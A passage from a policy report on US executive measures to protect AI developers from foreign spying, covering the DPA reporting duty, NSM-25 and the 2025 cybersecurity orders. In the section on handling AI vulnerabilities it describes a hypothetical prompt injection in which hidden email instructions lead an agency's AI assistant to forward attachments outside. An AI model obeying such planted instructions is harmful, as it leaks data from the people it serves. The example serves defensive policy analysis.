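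Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists questioned whether Section 705 extended this far. Two of their early arguments were that the DPA is about production, not restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. LawAI called these arguments legally dubious. The law's wording supports that judgment, since Section 705 authorizes information gathering and the DPA's stated purpose includes meeting defense needs in peacetime.

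Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues more carefully that Section 705 covers only information the president needs to carry out the DPA, which exists to ensure that critical goods and services are available for national defense. Past presidents used the DPA for minerals, vaccines and ventilators, whereas AI was not in short supply. Mehra argues that the order rested on vague worries about bias, fraud and lost jobs, and that the reports would mainly have helped the government design future regulation. Courts might also have applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political significance.

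Much of this applies better to the order as a whole than to section 4.2. The language about bias and jobs comes from the order's opening statements of purpose, while section 4.2 deals with training, weights, weapons and hacking. Commerce made its own link to defense in September 2024, arguing that makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software would increasingly build on these models, so the government had to know whether enemies could disable or manipulate them. It also wanted to know whether safeguards against theft by foreign adversaries were adequate. Mehra accepts that courts would probably defer to an order requiring companies to disclose security vulnerabilities as a guard against foreign adversaries. The questions about protecting weights came close to that and were probably the easiest part of section 4.2 to defend.

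The argument about cost also looks weak. Mehra expected compliance to require significant investment and perhaps to delay products. Commerce estimated that its proposed rule would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the expense would be small for a company that trains models on this scale.

The critics have a stronger case about how long the duty would last. Earlier section 705 surveys had collected information at a single point in time, and LawAI, which was otherwise sympathetic, considered open-ended reporting in peacetime unusual enough to raise concerns about executive overreach. It pointed out that President George H. W. Bush had objected in 1992 to using the section in peacetime to collect industrial data from companies. An article in Lawfare argued that Congress had intended Title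 VII, the part of the DPA that contains section 705, to play a marginal role, and that using it to govern frontier models went against that intent. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* quoted former senator Phil Gramm, who had called the act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law", and urged Congress to consider reforms before renewing it.

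No court ruled on the question. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and the order was revoked six months later. In February 2026, Rozenshtein observed that the precedent makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all. The Trump administration was then threatening to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms, a far more coercive step than requiring the reports that Republicans had called "overreach".

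A president could revive the reports only if the DPA remained in force. Most of its powers, including section 705, were due to lapse on 30 September 2026. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) gives the new expiry date as December. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the act to 2031. The bill would limit when a president can force companies to put government contracts first, but would also widen the definition of "national defense", which could make demands for information easier to justify.

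## The October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to describe their own defenses. On 24 October 2024, he issued NSM-25, which assigned the intelligence agencies work on the attackers. President Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called it "outdated".

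NSM-25 is nearly 40 pages long, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Much of the memorandum concerns how defense and intelligence agencies should use AI themselves. Section 3.2, which is about a page long, deals with foreign spying on American AI developers.

### The policy and the reasons for it

In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden wrote that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" the results of American AI work for their own national security. He listed four methods rivals had used: research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced hacking. He did not name China, which CSIS calls the United States' most formidable competitor in AI.

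Biden made it government policy to protect the AI intellectual property and related infrastructure of industry, civil society and universities from foreign intelligence threats. Agencies would also give these organizations "appropriate Government assistance" as necessary. This went well beyond NSPM-33, because a frontier developer that funded all its own work could now expect some help.

However, the policy placed no duty on the companies. All four tasks in Section 3.2 were for government bodies, and developers could ignore any resulting advice.

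The case for involving the intelligence agencies rests largely on the different expertise of government and industry. Emelia Probasco of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that technology companies know a great deal about AI, while the government knows more about foreign threats. In *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, Janet Egan doubted that data centers could fully fend off sophisticated state hackers without more help from the national security community. CSIS added that spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on AI models would make little sense if China could steal them cheaply.

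### The review of intelligence priorities

The first task was a review of US intelligence priorities. Biden gave the National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) 90 days to examine two documents. The President's Intelligence Priorities sets out the subjects on which the president most wants information. The National Intelligence Priorities Framework turns those priorities into more detailed guidance that agencies use to decide where to assign people and equipment.

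The reviewers had to recommend changes to help the agencies identify and assess foreign intelligence threats to American AI. The review also covered closely related industries, such as chip design and production. Sam Howell of CNAS thought Chinese spying on chip companies had intensified since the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. Howell cited a marked increase in lawsuits over stolen intellectual property. Howell also cited reports from several major chip companies of unprecedented attempts at theft, but described these reports as anecdotal.

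Priorities matter because agencies collect far more than they can study. Suppose an agency intercepts a message suggesting that a foreign service is trying to recruit an engineer at an American AI company. If the subject ranks low, the message may wait weeks to be translated. A higher ranking makes it more likely that somebody reads it in time.

Biden asked only for recommendations. Someone then had to accept them, and the agencies had to move analysts and collectors from other targets or hire new ones. Even a successful review would have better informed the government, but it would not necessarily have made any company safer, because a company's safety depends on what officials share with it.

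### Critical nodes

ODNI had 180 days to identify the critical nodes in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security had to help, and ODNI had to continue the work after the deadline.

Biden did not define a critical node or name one, but a break-in at the chip designer Nvidia shows what an entry on the list might have looked like. CSIS, citing a 2022 press report, says criminals stole designs for graphics cards, the source code of an AI rendering system, and the usernames and passwords of more than 71,000 employees. ODNI would have had good reason to treat Nvidia as a critical node because many American developers train their models on its chips. The stolen passwords would be a plausible way in, because a foreign service could buy them from the criminals and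 log in as an employee.

ODNI's task covered sabotage and interrupted supplies as well as theft. Michael Depp of CNAS observed that keeping the supply chain running gets less attention than keeping chip technology away from rivals. He mentioned recent Israeli supply chain attacks and fears that bad weather could halt production. Biden limited ODNI's list to what foreign actors could do, however, so it would not have included weather.

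The same agencies then had a continuing duty to take "all steps, as appropriate and consistent with applicable law" to reduce the risks. This is the most forceful wording in section 3.2, but it let each agency decide which steps were appropriate and confined them all to the powers they already had. The Justice Department could investigate a suspected theft, and Commerce could restrict exports to a foreign company that was trying to steal chip designs. Neither could use the memorandum to make an American chip designer improve its security.

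Biden set no deadline for reducing the risks and no way to measure them. He also did not require ODNI to tell companies they were on the list, so a company could have been a critical node without knowing it.

### Gray-zone methods and critical technical artifacts

Biden also wanted to guard against what he called "gray-zone methods" of obtaining American technology. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) describes these as tactics that do not trigger a clear legal response. Biden's two examples were technology transfer and data localization requirements. A government might let an American company sell in its market only if the company shares its technology with a local partner, or it might require the company to keep data on servers inside the country, where local officials can access it more easily. Prosecutors cannot charge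 theft in either case because the company consents.

The memorandum calls the most valuable things a developer could lose "critical technical artifacts". The definition in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) covers information, usually specific to one model or a group of related models, that would "substantially lower the costs" of recreating, attaining or using a model's capabilities if someone other than its developer had it. Model weights qualify, and in some cases so do the training data and code. Biden left room for other items in case developers start building models differently.

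This definition depends on how much money the information would save someone else. If a developer spends $500 million on training a model, a thief who gets the weights avoids that entire expense and only needs hardware to run the model. A thief who gets the code and data still has to pay for a training run, but can skip many of the experiments that led up to it. A confidential customer list might be worth a lot to a competitor, but it would not count because it would save nothing on building the model.

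Egan welcomed the term because it extended the government's attention beyond weights to other sensitive property such as algorithms. The term probably still excludes most of what Linwei Ding copied from Google, because designs for chips and networking cards are not specific to any model.

Biden attached only one task to these ideas, and he gave it to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury. The committee reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses and some smaller investments in them, and the president can block a deal that threatens national security. NSM-25 told the committee to consider, as appropriate, whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to proprietary information about AI, including training techniques, algorithmic improvements, hardware advances and critical technical artifacts. Designs like those Ding took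 would count as hardware advances.

The instruction is most relevant to small investments. Suppose a foreign fund buys a minority stake in an American AI start-up and asks for monthly technical briefings. The fund would learn which training methods work, even without receiving the model weights or controlling the company. If the law lets the committee review the investment, the committee should consider that access under Biden's instruction. It could then approve the deal on the condition that the start-up cancels the briefings.

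The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, presented this instruction as a way to deal with gray-zone methods by banning harmful transactions. The committee is poorly suited to that job because it reviews foreign investment in American businesses, while both of Biden's examples are demands that foreign governments make of companies that want to operate abroad. Most such cases would involve no investment for the committee to review. The instruction works better against the investment schemes that Biden mentioned at the start of section 3.2. It also needed no preparatory report, because the committee already had powers from Congress and could apply the instruction to its next case.

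### Two promises in the fact sheet

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) described NSM-25 in stronger terms than Biden had used in the memorandum. It stated that NSM-25 made collecting intelligence on competitors' operations against the American AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority" and directed agencies to give AI developers the "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information" they needed to keep their inventions secure.

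Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, repeated both promises that day at the National Defense University. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), he said the new priority "means more resources and more personnel". He compared sharing threat information to what the government already did for other parts of the private sector.

The public text of the memorandum only partly fulfills the first promise. Biden ordered a review of the priorities, but he did not rank spying on AI companies against other subjects or provide any money. The White House may have raised the priority separately, or in the memorandum's classified annex, and left the details to the 90-day review.

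The promise of timely information has even less support, because section 3.2 does not require any agency to warn developers and sets no deadline for warnings. The closest provisions are the general policy of assistance and the duty to reduce risks at critical nodes. In section 3.3, Biden directed the Defense Department, CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to publish unclassified guidance, where appropriate, on known AI vulnerabilities and threats and on how to avoid them during training and deployment.

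Published guidance of this kind is useful and might advise every developer to limit the number of employees who can copy model weights, but it would not warn one developer that a foreign service has approached a particular employee. Agencies usually classify information like that. To share it, they would have to declassify it or find someone at the company with a security clearance, and Section 3.2 does not provide for either.

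Some press coverage missed this difference. Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024) attributed both promises to the memorandum. AIP, a physics organization that publishes science policy news, also attributed the "top-tier" label to it. A developer relying on these reports would have expected warnings, although no public order directed any agency to send them.

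### The AI Safety Institute and the AI Security Center

The fact sheet also described the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, as industry's "primary port of contact" in the government. A senior official told reporters on the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024) that NSM-25 was the institute's formal charter.

The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing of frontier models, before and after their release. If an agency found that people could use a model to significantly harm public safety, the institute would also tell the developer. The memorandum gave the institute no role in investigating espionage, so a company that suspected an employee of spying would still call the FBI.

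The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, provided that companies cooperated. It had to find out whether the models could help hackers, speed up the development of chemical or biological weapons, or carry out malicious acts on their own. According to the law firm Covington, the institute had already signed agreements with two companies in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models. It also had 180 days to write guidance for developers on testing models and managing their risks.

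Biden gave the AI Security Center 120 days to develop the ability to run quick, systematic classified tests of how far AI models could detect, generate or worsen cyber threats. All agencies that tested AI systems had to share their results with the institute within 30 days.

These tests measure what a model could do in the wrong hands, not how easily someone could steal it. Agencies with limited staff for counterintelligence could still use the results to decide which developers need protection most. Testing may also create more copies of models that spies could try to steal. Biden told the Energy Department, which was to test models for nuclear dangers, to arrange the rapid and secure transfer of companies' models to its facilities.

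Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET counted eight tasks due in the following year that were wholly or partly the institute's responsibility, and warned that it lacked significant funding and staff. Shea-Blymyer also found the division of work between the institute and expert agencies such as the National Security Agency unclear. This could easily confuse developers, because one agency might contact them about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and another about hackers trying to steal the model.

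The technology trade association ITI praised the institute's larger role, as Parrish and colleagues reported. The R Street Institute's *Implications of Biden’s national security memorandum for artificial intelligence* was more cautious and recommended carefully watching this growing role in national security.

### Deadlines, results and the classified annex

Biden signed NSM-25 only 88 days before he left office, so all its deadlines for tasks related to protecting AI developers fell after his successor took office.

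| Task | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Review intelligence priorities | National Security Council staff and ODNI | 22 January 2025 (90 days) |
| Develop classified testing for cyber threats | AI Security Center | 21 February 2025 (120 days) |
| Identify critical nodes and the ways foreign actors could compromise them | ODNI, with five departments and other intelligence agencies | 22 April 2025 (180 days) |
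| Seek to test at least two frontier models; issue guidance to developers | AI Safety Institute | 22 April 2025 (180 days) |
| Report to the president on progress | Seven departments and agencies, including ODNI | 21 July 2025 (270 days), then yearly |
| Reduce the risks to critical nodes | ODNI and the agencies helping it | None; continuing |
| Weigh access to AI know-how in foreign investments | Committee on Foreign Investment | None |
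| Publish unclassified security guidance | Defense Department, CISA, FBI and AI Security Center | None |

The review of intelligence priorities was due two days after the inauguration, an awkward time because a new president appoints a new national security adviser and usually replaces many of the staff. Before Biden left office, the public text required agencies only to set up two working groups, one on buying AI and one on coordinating its use. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS noted at the time that any deadline after 20 January 2025 would depend on whether the next administration chose to "take up the baton".

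The White House published a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, on the day it released the memorandum. The framework sets rules for how agencies use AI, such as a ban on removing humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons, and was not meant to protect companies from spies.

The results of the two main tasks in section 3.2 are much harder to trace. Biden did not require anyone to publish the recommendations on intelligence priorities or the list of critical nodes, and ODNI had good reason to keep both secret. ODNI could have finished both tasks without publishing either document.

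The yearly progress reports were the main check on the agencies. The State, Defense, Commerce and Energy departments, ODNI and two other bodies had to report to the president in detail on their work for at least five years after the first report. The Justice and Homeland Security departments did not have to report, although both shared the duty to reduce risks at critical nodes. ODNI's report would have covered the FBI, which is part of the intelligence community, but not CISA, which is outside it. The president might therefore have learned little from these reports about CISA, which helps companies defend their networks.

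The reports also had to cover the tasks in the classified annex, which shows that the annex contained orders. Its subject is less clear. Biden wrote that it dealt with sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. On the press call, a senior official said that it "primarily addresses adversary threats", a description broad enough to include theft from American companies. If Biden did order agencies to send developers timely warnings, the order is probably in the annex.

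### Favorable and critical assessments

Commentators who discussed the counterintelligence provisions mostly liked them. In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation considered the memorandum's strongest part to be the actions under its first objective, which included the work on critical nodes, closer scrutiny of foreign investment and the AI Safety Institute's testing. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate intelligence committee, welcomed the memorandum more generally. According to FedScoop, he was "heartened" that the administration had acknowledged AI's consequences for the economy, national security and democracy.

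The sharpest criticism was of the agencies' own use of AI. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that national security agencies "must not be left to police themselves" as they use powerful new technologies on people in the United States. In a collection published by Just Security, an online law and policy forum, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center complained that the work would be done almost entirely in secret. In the same collection, Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, pointed out that Biden had required several reports to the president or the national security adviser but none to Congress.

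Deeks's objection also applies to section 3.2. Counterintelligence officers can't tell the public which spies they are watching, but that doesn't justify leaving out Congress, whose intelligence committees regularly handle classified material. Congress would also have had to approve any new money for the extra personnel Sullivan promised.

Biden's immigration policy creates another difficulty. In section 3.1, he made it a national security priority to bring foreign AI experts to the United States. He gave his national security adviser 90 days to convene the agencies and explore faster visas for people who work with sensitive technologies. They were to consider narrowing the criteria for referring applicants for an additional security review. Paul Scharre of CNAS supported easier entry for top scientists and called the existing barriers the country's "biggest own-goal" in the global AI competition.

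But Biden had also listed insiders among the four methods of espionage. He asked for "all appropriate vetting" of the newcomers, though Constanza Vidal Bustamante of CNAS observed that he had not defined this. It was unclear, for example, whether officials would consider an applicant's ties to countries of concern, or whether the same checks would apply to companies and universities. Vetting is probably the best way to reconcile the two aims, because American companies need these experts and very few are likely to be spies. Biden left the details to the agencies, which had less than three months before the change of president.

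Patel warned that nobody could be certain the memorandum would survive a new administration. After Trump won the election, Covington's lawyers thought he might rescind, replace or keep it. They saw some reason to expect continuity, because in 2019 he had signed an order calling for a plan to protect critical American AI technologies from foreign competitors and adversaries.

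## The cybersecurity orders of January and June 2025

Four days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). Most of it concerns the government's own networks and the software that agencies buy. One section deals with AI, mainly as a tool for defending against hackers. President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office but left Executive Order 14144 unchanged until 6 June 2025, when he narrowed it with Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025).

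Both presidents called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to the government, the private sector and critical infrastructure, and Trump added Russia, Iran and North Korea. Neither singled out AI developers as a target.

### What Trump kept and cut

| Provision | Biden's version | Trump's version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI to defend energy infrastructure | Energy Department to launch a pilot within 180 days of the end of a Pentagon AI contest | None | Cut |
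| AI models for cyber defense | Defense Department to set up a program by 13 October 2025 | None | Cut |
| Research priorities | Four agencies to prioritize four topics by 15 June 2025 | None | Cut |
| New datasets for cyber defense research | The same four agencies to prioritize funding by 15 June 2025 | None | Cut |
| Existing datasets | The same four agencies to open them to academic researchers by 15 June 2025 | Same task, due 1 November 2025 | Kept, with a later deadline |
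| AI vulnerabilities and signs of compromise | Defense, Homeland Security and ODNI to add them to existing processes by 15 June 2025, coordinating with the White House budget office | Same task, due 1 November 2025, coordinating with more White House offices | Reworded |
| Opening statement | AI could transform cyber defense, so the government must speed up its development and use | AI could transform cyber defense | Shortened |

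The energy pilot would have tested whether AI could find software flaws, install fixes automatically and spot malicious activity, including on the systems that control physical equipment. It was meant to build on the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency. The pilot might have made the power supply of AI data centers a little safer, but it would not have helped stop spies from copying AI models.

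The research priorities for NIST, the NSF and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security mattered more to AI developers. The four topics were how people and AI could work together on cyber defense, the security of AI coding assistants, methods for designing secure AI systems, and ways to prevent and recover from attacks on AI. Better design methods could help a company limit who can copy its model weights. Research on coding assistants was relevant because a compromised assistant could insert a back door into a developer's software.

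Trump also dropped the push for new "labeled" datasets, such as network records in which experts have marked the attacks. Researchers use these datasets to train and test defensive tools, and old ones become less useful as attackers change their methods.

According to JD Supra's *Cybersecurity, AI, and EO 14306*, the White House fact sheet presented the changes as refocusing AI cybersecurity work on vulnerabilities "rather than censorship". That explanation is hard to reconcile with Biden's order, whose AI section had no provisions on speech or online content. GovWin's *Trump's Cybersecurity Order Adjusts Requirements for Software, AI and Other Technologies* lists the energy partnership and the research directions among the parts Trump eliminated. He did not forbid the work, so the departments could have continued it on their own, but it is unclear whether they did.

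### Handling an AI vulnerability

The most practical provision to survive the June order requires three agencies to handle flaws and break-ins in AI software through the processes they already use for other software. Trump did not ask for a new office or database.

An agency typically keeps an inventory of the software it runs. When someone reports a flaw in one of those products, security staff record it, judge how dangerous it is, assign someone to fix it and set a deadline. According to *The President's Executive Actions on AI Have a Lot to Say*, a blog post by the cloud security company Wiz, a 2026 federal directive requires agencies ranking flaws to consider whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether the system is exposed to the internet and how much damage an attack could do. The previous rules gave agencies 15 or 30 days to fix most serious flaws.

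If attackers get in, staff open an incident record, report the break-in and share "indicators of compromise". These are traces of an attack that other organizations can look for on their own systems, such as the address of the attacker's server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file.

AI does not fit easily into this routine. For example, an agency might use an AI assistant to summarize officials' email, and a foreign intelligence service might send a message with hidden instructions for the assistant to forward recent attachments to an outside address. If the agency has done what Trump asked, its staff treat this as a security incident, though a help desk might otherwise dismiss it as a chatbot error. They find out which attachments the assistant forwarded, and they give other agencies the sender's address and the wording of the hidden text.

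Fixing the flaw is harder. With ordinary software, the supplier usually issues a patch and the agency can check that every machine has it. A language model may still follow hidden instructions some of the time after its developer has retrained it, so the agency may have to stop the assistant from sending email at all, and somebody then has to decide whether the flaw counts as fixed.

The duty does not apply to national security systems, which include the government's classified networks. Biden told the Pentagon to draft matching requirements for those systems within 90 days, and Trump left that instruction in place.

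Neither president specified who should receive the indicators. The text refers to the agencies' processes and to coordination between agencies, so an AI developer has no right to see the indicators. Homeland Security could still pass them on through CISA's alerts. This would be especially useful if intruders had exploited a flaw in the software used to run a model, because the same flaw might let intruders copy the weights from the developer's own servers.

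### The 1 November 2025 deadlines

Both surviving AI tasks fell due in the middle of a government shutdown. There appears to be no public record that the Defense Department, Homeland Security or ODNI added AI vulnerabilities to their processes by the deadline. *August, September, and October 2025 Cybersecurity Developments Under the Trump Administration* (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2025), a survey by Covington lawyers published eleven days after the deadline, mentions neither task. This absence is weak evidence that nothing happened, because Trump did not require the agencies to announce that they had finished, and an agency could have complied by changing an internal manual.

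There is also no clear public evidence that any of the four agencies released datasets because of the order. NIST's *Executive Order 14306* (2025) lists opening existing datasets among the institute's responsibilities, but NIST last updated the page in July, more than three months before the deadline. An agency that released nothing new might still have complied, because agencies had to open datasets only "to the maximum extent feasible" and could take business confidentiality and national security into account.

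NIST did start work on the order's more general software tasks. By July 2025 it had published a draft update to its security guidance on installing patches safely. The final version was due on 2 September.

The deadline also came at a bad time for sharing information with companies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had lapsed on 30 September, as Cassidy and colleagues reported. The law limited companies' liability when they shared information about cyber threats, and exempted what they told the government from disclosure under public records laws. Companies could still share information without it, but an AI developer that found signs of a foreign intruder on 1 November had a legal reason to hesitate before sharing them.

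### Rules for software suppliers

Biden's strongest leverage over companies in the January order was the government's purchasing power. The White House budget office already required agencies to collect forms from software suppliers attesting that they followed certain secure development practices. Biden wanted to write this requirement into federal contracts and verify the attestations. Suppliers would have sent CISA their forms and supporting evidence, CISA would have tested a sample, and the national cyber director would have published the results. Biden encouraged the director to refer companies to the attorney general if their attestations failed the check.

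He also planned a broader rule. NIST had until 13 September 2025 to identify minimum cybersecurity practices for businesses. The agencies that write federal contract rules would then have taken steps to require contractors to follow those practices when working under a contract and when developing technology products for the government.

These plans would probably have covered a frontier developer that sold a chatbot to a federal agency. Better control over who can change the product's code would have made hacking harder. But the contract rules would not necessarily have covered an unreleased model on a separate system, and a developer with no federal customers could have ignored them. The rules also did little about insiders like Linwei Ding.

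Trump removed both plans in June 2025. The existing form requirement lasted until January 2026, when his budget director rescinded it. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the process "unproven and burdensome" and told agencies to develop their own policies according to the risks they face. Agencies may still ask for the form, or require suppliers to list the components in their software. *Software De-Simplified* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell, says many in industry had already taken the earlier change as a sign that the administration disliked the attestations.

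Not everyone in industry agreed that the attestation requirements were a burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner wrote on behalf of SAFECode, a software security group, that the form was not especially burdensome because almost any company with a mature security program would meet the standard behind it. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered only some of NIST's recommended practices. If Lipner is right, the requirement placed little burden on well-run developers but probably didn't improve their security much either, and it would have mattered most for careless suppliers.

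WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Modifies Cybersecurity Requirements to Be Imposed on Federal Contractors* (2025) interprets the June order as a sign that Trump would remove requirements he saw as barriers to business but keep those that protect the government's own systems. Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes the order as moving cybersecurity responsibilities to industry or removing them. Either way, AI developers had more freedom to decide how well to protect themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump's June 2026 order went further in telling agencies to work with companies on AI security.

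One surviving provision could indirectly help AI developers. Biden told NIST to write guidelines on how cloud companies manage access tokens and cryptographic keys, the digital credentials that let people and programs into a system or unlock its data. NIST still listed this task among its duties after Trump's changes. Developers often train and run models in commercial clouds, so a spy with a stolen credential might reach a model's weights while looking like an ordinary user. Under the January order, the guidelines would also inform the security requirements for cloud services the government buys. A cloud company might then apply the same safeguards to all its customers, or only to a separate government service.

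### Sanctions on foreign hackers

Biden also revised a 2015 order that lets the Treasury Department freeze the American property of malicious hackers. The new text covers people behind hacking from abroad that steals intellectual property or confidential business information for commercial gain, and foreign companies that knowingly use information stolen this way. In both cases, Treasury must find that the theft threatens, or is reasonably likely to threaten, national security, foreign policy or the economy. The order also covers people who attempt such acts or help a hacker with money or technology.

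Trump kept almost all of this but replaced "any person" with "any foreign person". Treasury can therefore still sanction a Chinese company that uses stolen model weights, but it cannot use these powers against an American who helped, so that case would fall to prosecutors.

Treasury used the amended order on 24 February 2026, in a case that resembled a theft an AI developer might fear, though it did not involve AI. According to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*, the Russian business Operation Zero had bought at least eight stolen hacking tools from a former employee of an American defense contractor. The tools exploited software flaws and were meant only for the US government and its allies. Treasury accused Operation Zero of reselling them to at least one unauthorized user, and froze any property under US jurisdiction that belonged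 to the business, its owner or several associates. The former employee pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets.

On the same day, the State Department sanctioned Operation Zero under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, the first time it had used that law. Eight months later, it used the act against Ding's company, Zhisuan. The act may be easier to use against companies that benefit from an insider's theft than Treasury's powers, which require hacking or other "cyber-enabled" activity.

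Sanctions are unlikely to deter an intelligence service that does no business in the United States, but a commercial AI company has more to lose, especially if it needs dollars or American customers. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese AI developers in July 2026, but it is unclear whether Treasury followed through. The Commerce Department can also restrict exports to companies by putting them on its Entity List. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developers to that list over allegations of distillation.

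## What the new administration revoked, kept and left in doubt, 2025 to 2026

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump issued *Executive Order 14148*, which revoked 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order on AI (White House, 2025). In the order's opening statement, Trump attacked diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, but gave no reason for revoking the AI order.

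NSM-25, which assigned the intelligence agencies their tasks on foreign spying, was not on the list. It stayed in force for another sixteen and a half months, more than five times its time in force under Biden.

### Two orders and three reviews

The revocation took effect immediately. Biden had relied partly on emergency powers for the section on foreign cloud customers. On 17 March, Trump reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House under the laws governing those powers, in a letter printed as *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025).

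Agencies' earlier actions under the 78 revoked directives remained in place, so Trump also ordered reviews. The directors of his domestic and economic policy councils had to examine all of those actions and, within 45 days, suggest more of Biden's directives to rescind or replace. The national security adviser had to review every national security memorandum Biden had issued for "harm to national security, domestic resilience, and American values", and recommend by 6 March which ones to rescind.

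Trump ordered the third review on 23 January in *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025). He told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser to immediately review all actions taken under Biden's AI order. They had to identify any that might conflict with a new policy of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance". The responsible agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as appropriate and within the law. Until they could do so, they had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.

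All three reviews could cover NSM-25, because Biden had issued it to carry out an instruction in Executive Order 14110. But Trump did not suspend the memoranda under review, so agencies still had to follow them.

In his January orders, Trump told senior officials to look for Biden's measures that conflicted with his own policy. An official applying that test might have objected to NSM-25's provisions on bias, but would have struggled to argue that watching for foreign spies held back American AI. Some accounts make the orders sound broader than they were. Klare (2026), for example, writes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Trump told senior officials to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI models.

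Executive Order 14179 also gave the same three advisers 180 days to write an action plan and submit it to Trump. The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025, one day after the deadline.

### What happened to Biden's directives

Biden's directives on AI and related security met four different fates:

| Fate | Example | What Trump's administration did |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked outright | Executive Order 14110 on AI | Revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
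| Rewritten | Two budget office memos on how agencies use and buy AI | Replaced both on 3 April 2025 |
| Left standing | Executive Order 14083 of 2022 on screening foreign investment | Left it off the January list |
| In force, with no public sign of use | The section of NSM-25 on foreign spying | Rescinded the whole memorandum on 5 June 2026 |

Two other measures from Biden's last weeks ended in 2025. On 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered exports of advanced chips and model weights, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*. On 23 July Trump revoked Biden's January order on AI infrastructure in a new order to speed up data center construction, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025).

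The budget office kept much of the earlier content when it rewrote its AI memos. Trump had given it 60 days for the revision, and it took 70. On the podcast episode *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* (Just Security), Joshua Geltzer, the National Security Council's legal adviser under Biden, saw a lot of continuity. Agencies still had chief AI officers and still had to test AI before using it for the most consequential purposes, but the new memos put less emphasis on equity and diversity. In June 2025, Trump similarly kept Biden's January 2025 cybersecurity order but narrowed it.

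The host, Brianna Rosen, pointed out that the new memos did not apply to the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. Trump had replaced Biden's AI rules for civilian agencies in less than eleven weeks, but national security agencies remained under NSM-25 for another fourteen months.

NSM-25's instruction to consider foreign access to AI know-how built on the order on foreign investment. The rescission of NSM-25 ended that instruction, but the Committee on Foreign Investment kept the powers Congress had given it and could still consider such access.

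### NSM-25 under Trump

Lawyers were unsure after the election whether Trump would keep NSM-25. One reason he might, according to the Institute for Law & AI, was that national security policy has traditionally shown a good deal of continuity between presidents.

Meanwhile, agencies had to decide how seriously to take the memorandum's deadlines. ODNI's list of critical nodes was due on 22 April, almost seven weeks after the national security adviser was supposed to recommend which memoranda to drop. In March, a presidential order still required the list, but the White House might cancel the requirement at any time, and few people outside the government would notice a delay. An ODNI manager could have let analysts finish the list or quietly given them more urgent work.

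In March, Trump issued a second list of rescissions, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which followed the reviews he had ordered in January. It did not rescind NSM-25 either. On the April podcast, Rosen described the memorandum as "still in place" for now. Geltzer presumed that the administration was reviewing it and said observers were in "wait and see mode".

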